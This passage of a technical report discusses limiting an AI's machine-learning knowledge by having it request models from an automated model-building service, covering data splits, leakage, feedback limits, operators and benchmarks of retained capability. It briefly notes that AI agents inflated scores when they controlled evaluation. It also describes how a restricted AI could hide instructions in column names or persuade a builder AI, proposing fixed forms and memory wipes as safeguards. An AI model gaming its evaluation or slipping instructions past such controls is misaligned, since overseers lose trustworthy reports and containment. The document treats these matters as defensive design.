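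ToolUniverse has a more ambitious fallback, in which a team of AI agents writes and tests a new tool from a plain-language description, and a person reviews it before it joins the library. For a science-restricted AI, this would again put agents with ML knowledge behind the interface. It would be safer to pass unmet requests to human curators, who could train a model and add it for everyone. But some scientific problems have needed a new kind of model that no curator would have had ready, and an AI that depends on the library alone would have to wait until curators added one.

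## Writing the request, limiting the reply and deciding who runs the service

A science-restricted AI will use any of these services by sending a request and getting a reply. The request determines what the model learns to predict and how the service tests it, and the reply determines what the AI can do with the result and how much machine learning it might pick up. The designer also has to decide who or what handles the request, which could be frozen software, a team of engineers or a second AI.

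### What the AI has to specify

Suppose the AI is looking for drugs and has 5,000 measurements of how strongly small molecules bind to proteins from 200 evolutionary families. It wants predictions for proteins from families that nobody has measured. Its request has to specify the target, the features (the inputs to the model), the split between training and test data, and the metric that scores the result.

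Choosing the prediction target mostly requires knowledge of biochemistry. Laboratories measure binding in several ways whose results are not interchangeable, and an AI that knows the field can pick one type of measurement or label each value with the method used.

Features take more work, because the AI has sequences and chemical structures but the model needs numbers. In *Can Tabular In-Context Learners Generalize to Biomolecular Property Prediction?*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model trained on protein sequences to turn each protein into a fixed-length list of numbers, and passed these to TabPFN-3. Across 217 sets of protein measurements, using a larger language model and adding descriptions of each mutation raised the average rank correlation between predicted and true values from 0.620 to 0.662. For small molecules, no pairing of encoding and predictor was best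 in every case. The AI should therefore send the raw sequences and structures, and the service should try several encodings.

### A flattering split and an honest one

If the service sets aside a random fifth of the 5,000 measurements for testing, nearly every family in the test set will also be in the training set. A model can then do well just by recognising the family. To see how well, write the binding strength of measurement j in family i as

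yᵢⱼ = μ + fᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, fᵢ is how far the family's average lies from it, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, including the effect of the particular molecule. Consider a predictor that ignores the molecule and always guesses the family's average, μ + fᵢ. If f and e are unrelated, the correlation between its guesses and the true values is

r = sd(f) / √(sd(f)² + sd(e)²)

where sd is the standard deviation. If family averages vary by 0.9 units and measurements within a family by 1.2, r is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. That looks like a useful model, but it has learned nothing about binding. When the service holds out whole families instead, the predictor has no average for a new family and can only guess μ every time, which is useless for telling strong binders from weak ones.

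Real data shows a similar pattern. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) assembled 18,759 measured pairs of proteins and molecules. On a random split, guessing the family average gave a correlation of 0.564, close to the 0.588 that Nesso-1, a deep learning model built to predict binding, scored overall. A random forest given only the protein, with no information about the molecule, scored about 0.64 to 0.65 on a random split but between 0.25 and 0.33 with families held out.

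The split also affects which model the AI gets. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found that, over all their data, Nesso-1 scored 0.588 and a random forest given the molecule's structure and the protein's composition scored 0.479. On families with five or fewer known structures, the forest scored higher, at 0.411 to Nesso-1's 0.324. A service that chose between them by the overall score would pick the worse model for the AI's new families. *KinForm* (2025) reports a similar reversal in predicting how fast enzymes work, where the setting that scored best on ordinary cross-validation did worst once the folds shared no sequences. The service therefore has to set the split before comparing candidates, and use the same kind of split to choose the model as in the final test.

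### Is a scientist's knowledge enough?

An AI that knows biology could ask for a split by protein family, but a dataset can contain more than one kind of similarity. In research on enzymes and their substrates (the molecules they act on), specialists kept similar enzymes from appearing in both the training and test sets, but did not do the same for substrates. The dataset had 12,010 enzymes and only 1,354 small molecules, so the same molecules often appeared in both sets.

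Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026), in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, retrained four published models on progressively stricter splits of that dataset. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen true pair above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| What the split keeps apart | AUROC of the four models |
|---|---|
| Very similar enzymes (the original split) | 0.930–0.955 |
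| Clusters of similar enzymes | 0.876–0.912 |
| Identical substrates | 0.565–0.792 |
| Clusters of similar substrates | 0.548–0.561 |
| Similar enzymes and similar substrates | 0.516–0.545 |

The models could make useful predictions for new enzymes but almost none for new kinds of molecule. The original score was therefore more or less reliable for testing known substrates on a newly discovered enzyme, but not for designing a new drug.

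The specialists knew machine learning and all the biology they needed, but they overlooked that a model can exploit any resemblance between training and test cases. Even careful splits by sequence can miss some resemblances because, as the review *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* points out, proteins with different sequences may share a fold or a binding surface. Choosing the split therefore requires a scientist's knowledge, but that knowledge isn't enough by itself. An AI that still understands statistics and held-out data could probably work out that it should ask whether the test cases resemble the training cases, but one whose developers had withheld all knowledge of statistical learning would have no reason to ask.

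The designer can take much of this burden off the AI with a fixed form. The form could ask a question any biochemist can answer, which is whether the new cases will involve proteins missing from the data, molecules missing from the data, or both. The service can then split the data with software such as DataSAIL, which separates cases by similarity. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* describes tests of this approach on molecular properties and drug targets.

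The service should also run several splits and report them from easiest to strictest, since nobody can tell beforehand how much the choice of split will affect the score. Sometimes the effect is small. *Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset with a Machine-Learning Layer* predicted where cells attach a particular chemical tag to proteins, and three stricter splits lowered an AUROC of about 0.91 by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. The service should do the splitting and scoring itself, because AI agents have inflated their scores when they controlled the evaluation.

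The metric should match the decision the predictions will inform. A family average doesn't help a chemist choose between two molecules for one protein, even if it correlates well with the data as a whole. The AI should describe the decision, such as "I will order 20 molecules to test against this protein", so that the service can measure how well the model ranks molecules for a single protein.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a bad default metric for data like the enzyme pairs. Most of those pairs were non-binding, so always answering "no" was right 74% of the time. On the split that separated similar substrates, none of the four models beat that.

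The service should compare every score with a simple baseline, and the AI can use its knowledge of the field to choose one. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ranked 643 compounds tested against a viral enzyme. The model Nesso-1 achieved a rank correlation of 0.486, but simply sorting the compounds by molecular weight gave 0.469. A chemist would think to try molecular weight, whereas generic software would probably compare the model only with guessing the average.

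### How much to send back

The service could return anything from bare predictions to the complete model.

An AI that receives only predictions can rank candidates and decide which to test in the laboratory, but it learns almost nothing about how the model works. It also cannot tell a good model from a bad one unless it submits some cases it has measured, leaves out the answers, and compares the predictions with its measurements. Withholding the model's score therefore makes it less convenient for a capable AI to work one out, but does not prevent it from doing so.

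Including uncertainty estimates makes the reply much more useful for planning experiments. Uncertainty can come from noise in the measurements, which more data of the same kind will not remove, or from a lack of similar training examples, which more data will fix. If the service reports the two separately, the AI can tell whether to improve its instrument or measure more molecules of an unfamiliar kind. *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025) found that AI agents could produce both kinds of estimate about as well as ensembles built by human experts, though people sometimes had to give the agents hints. The AI learns mostly about its own data from these estimates.

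The service could also report how many relatives of each queried protein were in the training data. Nesso-1's predictions had a correlation of 0.105 with the truth for proteins with no relatives in the reference database, and 0.551 for families with more than 300 structures. A biologist can immediately understand the count of relatives as a warning, and it reveals nothing about machine learning.

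A held-out score lets the AI decide whether to rely on the predictions, compare them with a slower physical calculation, and state their accuracy when it reports its findings. But the AI can also change a request slightly, see whether the score rises, and so learn which features and framings help. People learn much of machine learning this way.

Repeated scoring also makes the scores misleading. Suppose the service tests a model that is right 70% of the time on 100 cases. Chance alone moves the score by about √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points, in either direction. If the AI sends 20 versions of the request and the resulting models are all equally good, the best score will average about 79%, or somewhat less if the models make the same mistakes.

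Systems that build models automatically already limit feedback on held-out data in different ways. *CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave the validation answers to a separate evaluator, so the agents writing the models saw only the inputs and a score for each set of predictions. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) was stricter and never showed its agents a score on the hidden test. A service for scientists can take a middle course by allowing a handful of scores per dataset and saving some untouched cases for one final test. It can also return a rough grade, such as "clearly better than the baseline" or "no better", which is enough for many decisions.

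The most useful reply for a human scientist is the complete model with its code and a report, because other laboratories can then check the work and run the model themselves. The same reply would give a science-restricted AI a worked lesson in machine learning with every request. MLZero, an automated builder from Amazon Web Services (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025), returns its code and logs along with its predictions. Such logs show what the builder tried and how it fixed its errors, and an AI with a good grounding in mathematics would otherwise lack this practical experience.

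Some scientific work needs the model, though. A simulation may call an interatomic potential millions of times, and sending a request for each step would be impractical. In that case the service should run the simulation on its own computers and return the trajectories. People can archive the model and its full record where the AI has no access, so that others can reproduce the science. For most purposes the best default is probably to return predictions with uncertainty and a limited number of scores, all calculated on a split the service chose.

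### Frozen software or a team of engineers

Frozen software is the easiest operator to check, because its code is fixed, a reviewer reads it once, and every request goes through the same steps. But it is rigid. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, notes that classic systems such as Auto-sklearn cannot work out a new way to pose a problem. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), citing research from 2024, adds that such systems often fail to beat simple baselines when data is scarce. The criticism about scarce data now looks dated, at least for services built on tabular foundation models. With only eight labelled examples per protein, Guan and colleagues got an average rank correlation of 0.361 from TabPFN-3 and 0.308 from ridge regression, a standard linear method. With 64 examples, the figures were 0.537 and 0.461.

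Unlike frozen software, a team of engineers can reframe a badly posed request and find out why a model failed. They may also notice that a series of harmless-looking requests adds up to something odd. But engineers are slow. *AgentX* (2026), a report on recommendation systems at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, describes release cycles that often take weeks. An AI that could otherwise run hundreds of analyses a day would spend most of its time waiting.

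Engineers also like to explain their work, and a helpful note about why a network overfitted would give the AI some of the knowledge being withheld from it. Their replies should use the same fixed form that software would use. The form also gives the AI fewer opportunities to influence the engineers, which was part of the reason for keeping knowledge of people out of an AI.

### A second AI that knows machine learning

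The third possible operator is another AI that reads the request, writes the code and trains the model. Researchers have built many such systems with large language models, usually dividing the work among several copies of a model with different instructions.

Trirat, Jeong and Hwang (2025) describe a typical system in *AutoML-Agent*. A manager agent checks the user's instruction, asking for clarification if necessary, and another agent turns it into a structured specification. The manager then looks up outside knowledge and drafts several plans. A data agent and a model agent reason through how each plan would go, without training anything. The manager picks the most promising plan, and another agent writes and debugs the code, with checks between the stages. On six tabular datasets, the system was about eight times faster than SELA, a rival that trains candidate models as it searches, with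 similar or better results.

MLZero does more of its planning by trial and error. It turns the user's raw files into a description of the data, chooses a suitable machine learning library, then writes and runs code, using the error messages and a memory of earlier attempts to repair it. It completed 92% of 25 varied tasks, but only 69.3% without access to outside machine learning libraries, so a good part of its success came from software that people had written.

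Elaborate teams of agents may no longer be worth using. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four such systems with Malena, a single session in which one model can read files and run code. They tested every system on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours on the same hardware. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, Malena's entries would have won a medal in 62.5% of 30 competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the other systems. Letting the model run code, instead of only writing it, made the biggest difference of anything they tried. The elaborate systems did better than Malena only with a much smaller model. Scores on MLE-bench have also risen quickly, though the tests are not exactly comparable. In 2024 the best system won medals in 16.9% of the full set of 75 competitions, and in 2025 *CoMind* reached 36%.

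Ordinary AutoML is harder to beat when the data is a clean table. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* tested a loop in which Claude Code repeatedly edited a neural network and kept each change that improved its validation score. After 50 rounds on each of four datasets, the result was on average 0.1% worse than tuning the same network with standard software, and the loop cost $20 to $50 per dataset. The agent kept returning to a narrow set of ideas and was poor at choosing numerical settings such as the learning rate. In another test, the agent instead wrote a list of alternative components once, without seeing any data, and standard software searched the list. The result was 1.3% better than standard tuning and cost about $10 per model.

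A second AI is most useful when data arrives in messy files or the problem fits no standard template. It can take over the framing and diagnosis that frozen services leave to the user. On NatureBench's scientific problems, however, even strong builders usually fall short of specialists. Malena beat the best published result on only 21.7% of 40 tasks with the model GLM 5.2 and 26.7% with Kimi K3, even though Brilliantov and colleagues scored each run by its best submission.

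### Where the risk goes

If a second AI runs the service, the organisation still has an AI with the withheld knowledge, and anyone who steals it gets the ability to build models. The best builder is now a strong general model with access to a computer, so the second AI will probably be about as capable as the AI that the designer wanted to restrict, or more capable.

Separating the builder from the science-restricted AI still has some value. The builder can do short, narrow jobs without knowing what larger project they serve, while the science-restricted AI pursues long projects but cannot train anything. People can also monitor the channel between them. The arrangement fails if the science-restricted AI can talk freely to the builder, since it could ask how the model works or persuade the builder to do something outside the request. A fixed form without free text prevents most of this, provided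 that software also replaces column names and file descriptions with neutral labels, because the AI could hide instructions in the original text. Neutral labels would reduce accuracy somewhat where a builder relies on the meaning of a column.

Builders that learn from their own work are a greater concern. *AgentX* keeps records of every experiment and uses them to rewrite the instructions its agents follow. In a three-week trial, three copies turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for release, and each copy's output doubled every week. This is a modest form of the self-improvement a designer is trying to prevent, and it would happen inside the service.

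The simplest precaution is to wipe the builder's memory after each request. Stocker notes that most published systems already discard what they have learned when a session ends. Wiping the memory may not reduce performance much. In a small test on two Kaggle competitions, Stocker gave an agent a lasting memory of past solutions. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 81.5% on one, but on the other the agent without the memory improved more.

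*AgentX* also sorts automated builders by how much people still decide, and the lower levels are safer. At the lowest level, people define the task and most of the possible solutions. At the middle level, agents design and run their own experiments to improve a given score. At the top level, agents also choose the research questions, which a model-building service doesn't need them to do.

A designer can keep even more control by having the second AI only write components in advance, which a person then checks and frozen software runs. Simple models are easier to check.

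### Keeping the service up to date

A service that is not updated falls behind quickly. The BeyondArena rankings of June 2026 no longer held in October, so a service frozen in early summer would have been out of date by autumn. A builder based on a language model also goes out of date, because its knowledge of methods stops when its training does. Stocker cites the finding that such agents tend to choose outdated designs, which is why one of them, MLE-STAR, searches the web before it starts.

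Searching keeps the builder current, but it brings in outside advances without anyone reviewing them. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Machine Learning with Evidence-based Planning* (2026) describes a medical imaging system that retrieves published papers and takes its network designs, loss functions and hyperparameters from them, so it improves whenever someone publishes a better method. This benefits doctors, but it also means that a service a designer tested and approved in March will have changed by September.

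Scheduled updates are safer. A person could, for example, install the new version twice a year, run it on a fixed set of old requests and compare the results. They should also check what new kinds of request the update allows. TabPFN still takes a table and returns predictions, but its row limit grew a thousandfold in four years, and a service that gains that much capacity unnoticed may need new limits on what the AI can send. If a supplier replaces a narrow tool with a general language model, as Google did with its AutoML service for text, the designer should treat it as a new service.

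If an update changes predictions halfway through a project, the AI may also mistake the difference for a property of its molecules. The service should put a version number on each reply and let a project finish on the version it started with. If a project moves to a new version, the service can predict the earlier cases again so the AI can see how much of any change came from the software.

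## Measuring how much scientific capability is kept

After choosing a service, a designer still has to find out how much science the AI can do with it. One way is to take prediction tasks from published papers, have the AI attempt them with the service, and compare its results with the published ones. This is more useful than rankings such as TabArena's, which compare services with one another and not with the models scientists build for their own problems. Asking experts to attempt the same tasks would be more direct, but *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that it is hard to get the right experts for long enough.

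### From a trivial predictor to the published model

One paper reports a correlation and another an error in kelvin, so nobody can sensibly average their raw scores. Ellington and colleagues put every task on the same scale with a measure they call simple baseline strength (SBS):

SBS = (M_auto − M_trivial) / (M_expert − M_trivial)

M_auto is the score of the automatically built model, M_expert is the score of the published deep learning model, and M_trivial is the score of a predictor that always gives the same answer or follows a fixed rule. For example, guessing scores 0.50 on AUROC. If the published model scores 0.90 and the automatically built model scores 0.86, the SBS is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.36/0.40 = 0.90, so the automatically built model has recovered 90% of the gap between guessing and the published model. An SBS of zero means the automatically built model is no better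 than the trivial predictor, and an SBS above 1 means it beats the published model. The formula also works for error metrics, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

The SBS depends on the choice of trivial predictor. If sorting molecules by weight gave an AUROC of 0.70, and the designer used that rule as the trivial predictor, the same model's SBS would fall to 0.16/0.20, or 0.80.

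SBS can also hide differences that matter to a scientist. In one of the tasks, which predicts the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor has an error of 11.2 and the published model 0.254. An automated model with an error of 1.0 would have an SBS of 0.93, even though its error is four times the published model's. It can exaggerate small differences too. In a task on how well organic compounds dissolve in various solvents, the trivial error is 1.10 and the published error 0.95, so an automated error of 1.00 would give an SBS of only 0.67, even though it is just 5% worse than the published one. A designer should therefore also check whether the raw errors are small enough for the AI's purpose.

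### Results on 36 published tasks

Ellington and colleagues took their tasks from open-access papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. The tasks cover eight fields, with at least three tasks in each, and their subjects range from the strength of composite materials to the effects of mutations. Claude Opus 5 made five independent attempts at each task, and in each attempt it could write one script and run it once. Each task's result is the median of the attempts that produced predictions.

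The median was 95.5%, with 12 tasks at or above the published model, but the mean was only 85.7% because some tasks went badly. Six had an SBS below 0.5:

- the energy with which molecules stick to catalysts
- the energies of a fatty acid molecule, DHA, in different shapes
- the energies of other molecules in different shapes
- which mutations change how active a gene is
- where in the cell a protein ends up
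- which strands of DNA bind to each other

In all six, Claude received raw sequences, structures written as text, or atomic coordinates instead of a table of measurements. This can't be the whole explanation, because several tasks with the same kinds of input, including the carbon chains and RNA folding, scored close to 1. The rules may also have hurt, since they left Claude without a GPU or pretrained models, which are particularly useful for sequences and atoms. A service with a curated library could lift that restriction.

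Crashes were also common. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no predictions, 22 of them because of ordinary programming bugs. Each of the six weak tasks had at least one crash. Counting the failures as zero lowers the mean SBS to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. Mature frozen software should avoid most such bugs, but if a service writes new code for each request, a science-restricted AI will sometimes get nothing back and won't be able to repair the script.

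On a separate set of nine tasks, a single attempt had a mean SBS of 0.88 whether the time limit was 30 or 150 minutes. Letting Claude revise its work for five hours raised the mean to 0.96, but with so few tasks the gain could be chance. Claude also had access in the longer runs, but not the short ones, to documents that gave the published score for most tasks.

On the same nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues varied how much Claude knew about the study. Claude always received the metric and the columns' names and types.

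| What Claude also received | Median SBS |
|---|---|
| Full paper, all training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract, all training data | 0.83 |
| No paper text, all training data | 0.82 |
| Abstract, half the training rows | 0.80 |
| Abstract, a tenth of the training rows | 0.62 |
| Abstract, test inputs, no training data | 0.17 |
| Abstract only | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.00 |

Only the last three results differ from the first by more than chance could explain. Most of the difference came from the data, and little came from the paper. A model-building service may therefore be able to do its job without learning what the AI's larger project is.

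Leaving out the science altogether can greatly lower the score, as one task shows. The task is to predict the force of a person's fingers from recordings of nerve activity. In the main experiment, its documentation included an instruction to fit a separate model for each person and each direction of movement, and the median SBS was 1.01. Without that instruction it was 0.15, even when Claude had the full paper. A neuroscientist with no knowledge of machine learning might well know that nerve signals differ from person to person, so the request form should include a question about whether the data contains groups that behave differently, not just whether the new cases will come from new groups.

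Claude used its knowledge of machine learning to build these models, so a science-restricted AI with a fixed pipeline might do worse. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because 85 of the 157 working scripts used gradient-boosted trees, which almost any AutoML pipeline includes. But when the data was raw sequences or structures, Claude also had to convert it into numerical features before training.

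The choice of tasks probably makes the automated models look more capable than they are. Ellington and colleagues included only supervised prediction, where every training example has a known answer, and left out work such as designing new molecules. They could use only studies with public data, and an AI working on a new problem may have messier data. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or datasets during its own training. The documents it read gave the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, though no script in the main experiment used one.

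### Ready-made AutoML against published models

Studies that run off-the-shelf software on scientific data come closer to the proposed arrangement. In an early one, *Benchmarking AutoML for regression tasks on small tabular data in materials design*, Conrad, Mälzer and colleagues (2022) ran four AutoML tools, including Auto-sklearn and TPOT, with nearly all settings at their defaults. They used 12 datasets on concrete, metals and fibre composites, each with at least one published hand-built model.

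Conrad and colleagues divided each tool's R² by the published R². R² is the share of the variation in the target that a model explains, and always guessing the average gives about zero, so this ratio is the same as SBS. Auto-sklearn's median ratio was 1.02 after 15 minutes of training, and training for an hour did not improve it. The ratio varied a lot between tasks, with some below 0.6 and one at 1.36. Picking the best of the four tools for each task cut the typical error further below the published one, but they picked it using the test scores, which makes the result look better than it should.

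The tools were least reliable on the smallest datasets. On one with 122 samples, a tool's ratio ranged from 1.01 to −1.66 depending on which samples were in the test set. The tools also failed to match the published models that predicted two kinds of strength together for concrete reinforced with carbon nanotubes. They could predict only one target at a time, so they could not use the relationship between the two strengths.

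Tabular foundation models have since made small datasets easier to model. In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues (2026) applied TabPFN to explosives and similar compounds without any tuning. TabPFN beat the best published models on all three properties they tested, and two of the datasets covered fewer than 600 compounds. *Uncertainty-Guided Model Selection for Tabular Foundation Models in Biomolecule Efficacy Prediction* (2025) reports a similar result for short RNA molecules that silence genes. TabPFN predicted held-out data better than OligoFormer, a deep learning model built for the task, predicted its own training data.

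Both studies needed someone to describe the molecules in numbers first. Conrad and colleagues left out data that needed this step, including most of the well-known materials benchmark set MatBench, because none of their tools could do it. *Agentomics* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for thinking fixed AutoML tools have limited use on biomedical data.

One solution, which Guan and colleagues used for proteins, is to take the input numbers from a pretrained neural network. Glomsrud and colleagues gave TabPFN the representation of each molecule that the graph network Chemprop had learned, and TabPFN's predictions were more accurate than Chemprop's own. *In context learning Foundation models for Materials Property Prediction with Small datasets* (2026) used a similar method on six MatBench crystal-structure tasks and matched or modestly beat ALIGNN, a leading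 graph network. However, TabPFN replaced only the last layer of a graph network that had already trained on the task. A service that works this way could run without an expert on each request, but it would still rely on the expert's network.

Older AutoML pipelines sometimes outperform newer tools. In *Machine Learning–Driven Discovery of Sustainable Ionic Liquids for CO2 Capture*, the AutoML tool FLAML predicted four properties of salts that are liquid at low temperatures better than TabPFN did. It also beat conventional models, but the researchers had tuned those only lightly. Any automated tool looks good when compared with poorly tuned models, including published ones. An evaluation designer should therefore prefer tasks on which several groups have competed.

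One medical comparison comes very close to the arrangement at issue, with a doctor in place of the science-restricted AI. In *Comparing Auto-Machine Learning and Expert-Designed Models in Diagnosing Vitreomacular Interface Disorders* (Durmaz Engin, Gokkan and colleagues, 2025), an ophthalmologist built a model with Google's code-free AutoML service, using the default settings, and an engineer built a custom network from the same 900 retinal scans. Each model had to classify scans as healthy or as showing one of four disorders.

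The engineer's model was right on 95.8% of the test scans and the ophthalmologist's AutoML model on 91.4%. Always guessing one of the larger groups would be right about 22% of the time, so the ophthalmologist's SBS was about 0.94. The gap looks wider when measured by mistakes, since the AutoML model made about twice as many. Most of the difference came from two disorders that look alike. The AutoML model found 79.5% of epiretinal membranes (thin layers of scar tissue on the retina) and mistook 18% for lamellar holes (partial gaps in the retina), while the engineer's model found 95%. The test set had only about 180 scans, so the overall gap is about eight scans, and some of it could be luck.

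On hospital records, AutoML tends to perform about as well as a well-chosen standard model. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* compared AutoGluon with models chosen by researchers. On one dataset, AutoGluon's AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.831 for logistic regression, a simple method that doctors often use. On two others, it matched a random forest. This agrees with general rankings such as *TabBioMed* (2026), in which tabular foundation models reached the top five on 88 of 94 biomedical tables.

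Counting papers overstates the medical evidence. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning* reviewed 13 studies on predicting diabetes risk. Only two used a fully automated pipeline, and ten relied mostly on manual work.

The tool's own estimate of its accuracy is not a reliable basis for such a comparison. *Just Add Data*, which tests the AutoML platform JADBio on 360 biological datasets, found that several common AutoML packages severely overestimated their own performance. Claude had a milder form of this problem in the 36-task experiment, where its validation score was better than its test score in 102 of 153 attempts.

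The way the data is split can greatly change the estimate of how much capability is kept. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) compared older methods, such as groups of decision trees, with several kinds of neural network. The older methods won 38 of 52 comparisons when the test molecules were a random sample, but only 11 when the test molecules had different structures from the training molecules. Random splits would therefore overstate how much capability a service built on older methods keeps.

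### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested an AI without machine learning knowledge. The experiment that would settle the matter gives the same tasks to an unrestricted AI, to a restricted AI with the service, and to a restricted AI working alone. It is worth adding an unrestricted AI that may use only the service. The scores below are invented:

| Who attempts the tasks | How it gets a model | Mean SBS |
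|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | Builds its own | 0.95 |
| Unrestricted AI | Service only | 0.88 |
| Restricted AI | Service only | 0.80 |
| Restricted AI | Whatever it can manage alone | 0.35 |

Withholding model-building knowledge from an AI that has no automated machine learning service lowers its performance by 0.60. The service restores 0.45 of that, or 75%. Of the remaining 0.15, the service's limits account for 0.07, which a better service could reduce. The other 0.08 comes from the restricted AI asking for the wrong thing or misreading the reply, which calls for a better request form.

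The restricted and unrestricted AIs should differ only in their knowledge of machine learning. The cleanest way to do this is to train two models from scratch on the same data, but leave the machine learning text out for one of them, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text on biological threats. Their models were probably too small to carry out tasks like these, so a developer with far more computing power would have to train the pair. Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows would take less computing power, but the results would be hard to trust. A better pilot would use people, with scientists who have never trained a model taking the place of the restricted AI, much as Durmaz Engin and colleagues did with one ophthalmologist.

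The tasks should require more preparation than the ones Claude received, because Ellington and colleagues had already chosen the inputs, target and metric, which is much of the expert's work. Each task should therefore appear in both a prepared version and a raw version that contains only the original files and the scientific question. The papers should be newer than either AI's training data. An evaluator should score the results outside the service, on data splits that match how a scientist would use the predictions, and count failed attempts as zero.

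Expertise can also get in through the instructions. In *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, researchers asked ChatGPT to write a TPOT pipeline that predicts deaths after a hip fracture, and ran its code without changes, to see whether clinicians without specialist knowledge could get a usable model. But they had designed the prompt to reproduce the method they had used to build their own models. In the missing experiment, people who know machine learning should write the fixed form beforehand and give the restricted AI no other help with a particular task.

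The restricted AI's performance without the automated machine learning service will depend on which model-building skills its developers removed. An AI that has lost only deep learning would probably still do well on tabular data, so the service would matter mostly for images, sequences and atomic structures. An average over all tasks would hide this difference, so researchers should report results separately for each kind of data.

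Detecting a small loss of capability takes many tasks. In the 36-task experiment, the best and worst attempts at the same task typically differed by 0.10 in SBS, and on seven tasks by more than 0.2. If the difference between two arms varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average difference over n tasks is 0.2/√n. A real loss must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. At that 80% chance, the smallest detectable loss is about 0.19 with nine tasks and about 0.09 with 36. Detecting a loss of 0.05 would take about 125 tasks for each kind of data.

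## Finding what is lost without an expert

A fixed service can only choose within its search space, whereas an expert can change anything about a model, including its training data and loss function. Even with a good service, a science-restricted AI loses roughly the improvements that only an expert could make. Nobody has measured this loss directly, but researchers have let coding agents that know machine learning improve published scientific models, and have also limited one of those agents to tuning.

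### What expert agents add to published models

*Automating ML for Science* describes AGENT4SCI, a test built by a team from Anthropic and its Fellows Program. It has 20 benchmarks with 25 prediction tasks from 11 fields, including forecasting forest carbon, removing noise from dark-matter detectors and designing RNA. The team reproduced the best published model for each benchmark and gave it to a coding agent with the paper, code and training data. The agent then had 12 hours and eight H200 GPUs to improve the score without human help. In effect, the agent started from a simple baseline strength of 1, whereas Claude Opus 5 started from nothing in the 36-task experiment.

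The team measured improvement as the change in score divided by the starting score, with a fall in error counting as positive. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the published models by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex, running GPT-5.4, by 4.4%. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published model. The best gain on each benchmark ranged from 1.1% for the effects of protein mutations to 64.4% for the flow of power through electricity grids. A few large gains raise the averages. Two benchmarks supply more than half of Claude Opus's total improvement, and its median improvement was 5.6%.

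Most of the gains came from routine engineering. Claude Opus used tuning in 56% of its runs and changed the network's architecture in 44%. Agents also swapped in larger pretrained networks, trained for longer and averaged several models. They rarely made changes that depended on the scientific problem. They also judged novelty badly, and Claude repeatedly described a standard learning rate schedule as a creative breakthrough.

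To see how much tuning alone could do, the team gave Claude Opus the same hardware and time on six benchmarks but let it change only the existing settings, using random search and Bayesian optimisation. This is close to what a fixed service could do if it already contained the published model:

| Benchmark | Task | Gain from tuning only | Gain when free to change anything (mean of four runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
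| ATAT | Classifying objects in the sky whose brightness changes | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| DART-Eval | Predicting chromatin activity from DNA | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| TIDMAD | Removing noise from dark-matter signals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| CheMixHub | Predicting properties of chemical mixtures | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Mars-Bench | Finding landforms in images of Mars | 4.3% | 45.9% |
| PFDelta | Calculating power flow in a grid | 4.6% | 47.9% |

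Tuning captured less than half of the gain on every benchmark, so a service that only tunes one model would miss much of it. But a service can automate more than tuning. Much of the gain on Mars-Bench came from replacing one object detector, RetinaNet, with another, Faster R-CNN, which raised the detection score for volcanic cones from 16.5 to 30.4. A service with both detectors in a curated library would have found the better one by testing them on the user's images. A service can also include most of the agents' other routine steps, because those steps don't depend on the scientific question.

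On power flow, by contrast, the agent changed what the model was trained to do, which no list of models or settings would have included. Gains of this kind were also less reliable. Claude Opus improved Mars-Bench results by 44% to 48% in all four runs, but its power-flow gains were 64%, 65%, 33% and 29%, because it found the important idea in only two runs.

These figures probably understate what an AI without an expert would lose on a new problem. AGENT4SCI's agents started from a model specialists had designed for the task, and the original researchers had already tuned ten of the 20 models. A scientist with a new kind of data has no such model and would have to use the service's general designs instead. Newer agents may also improve models more than these did, since Claude Opus 4.6 is older than the Claude Opus 5 that Ellington and colleagues tested.

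### Short written guidance

The AGENT4SCI team then wrote three short documents to correct the agents' bad habits. In one, they told the agent to act as an eccentric scientist who despises tuning, review the literature before touching the code, and run its boldest ideas first. In another, they explained how to keep all the GPUs busy. The third required the agent to stop every hour and answer questions such as whether a specialist in the field would find its current experiment interesting.

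With this guidance, Claude Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. Claude did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, although its median improvement rose only from 5.6% to about 8.5%. Codex did better on only 12, and on power flow it ended up worse than the published model. The team wrote the guidance after studying failures on these same benchmarks, so it may help less elsewhere.

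The guidance prompted the agents to use knowledge they already had or could look up. It contained no facts about power grids or forests and no instruction in network design, so it would do little for an AI that lacked that knowledge. It could still help a second AI that builds models inside the service.

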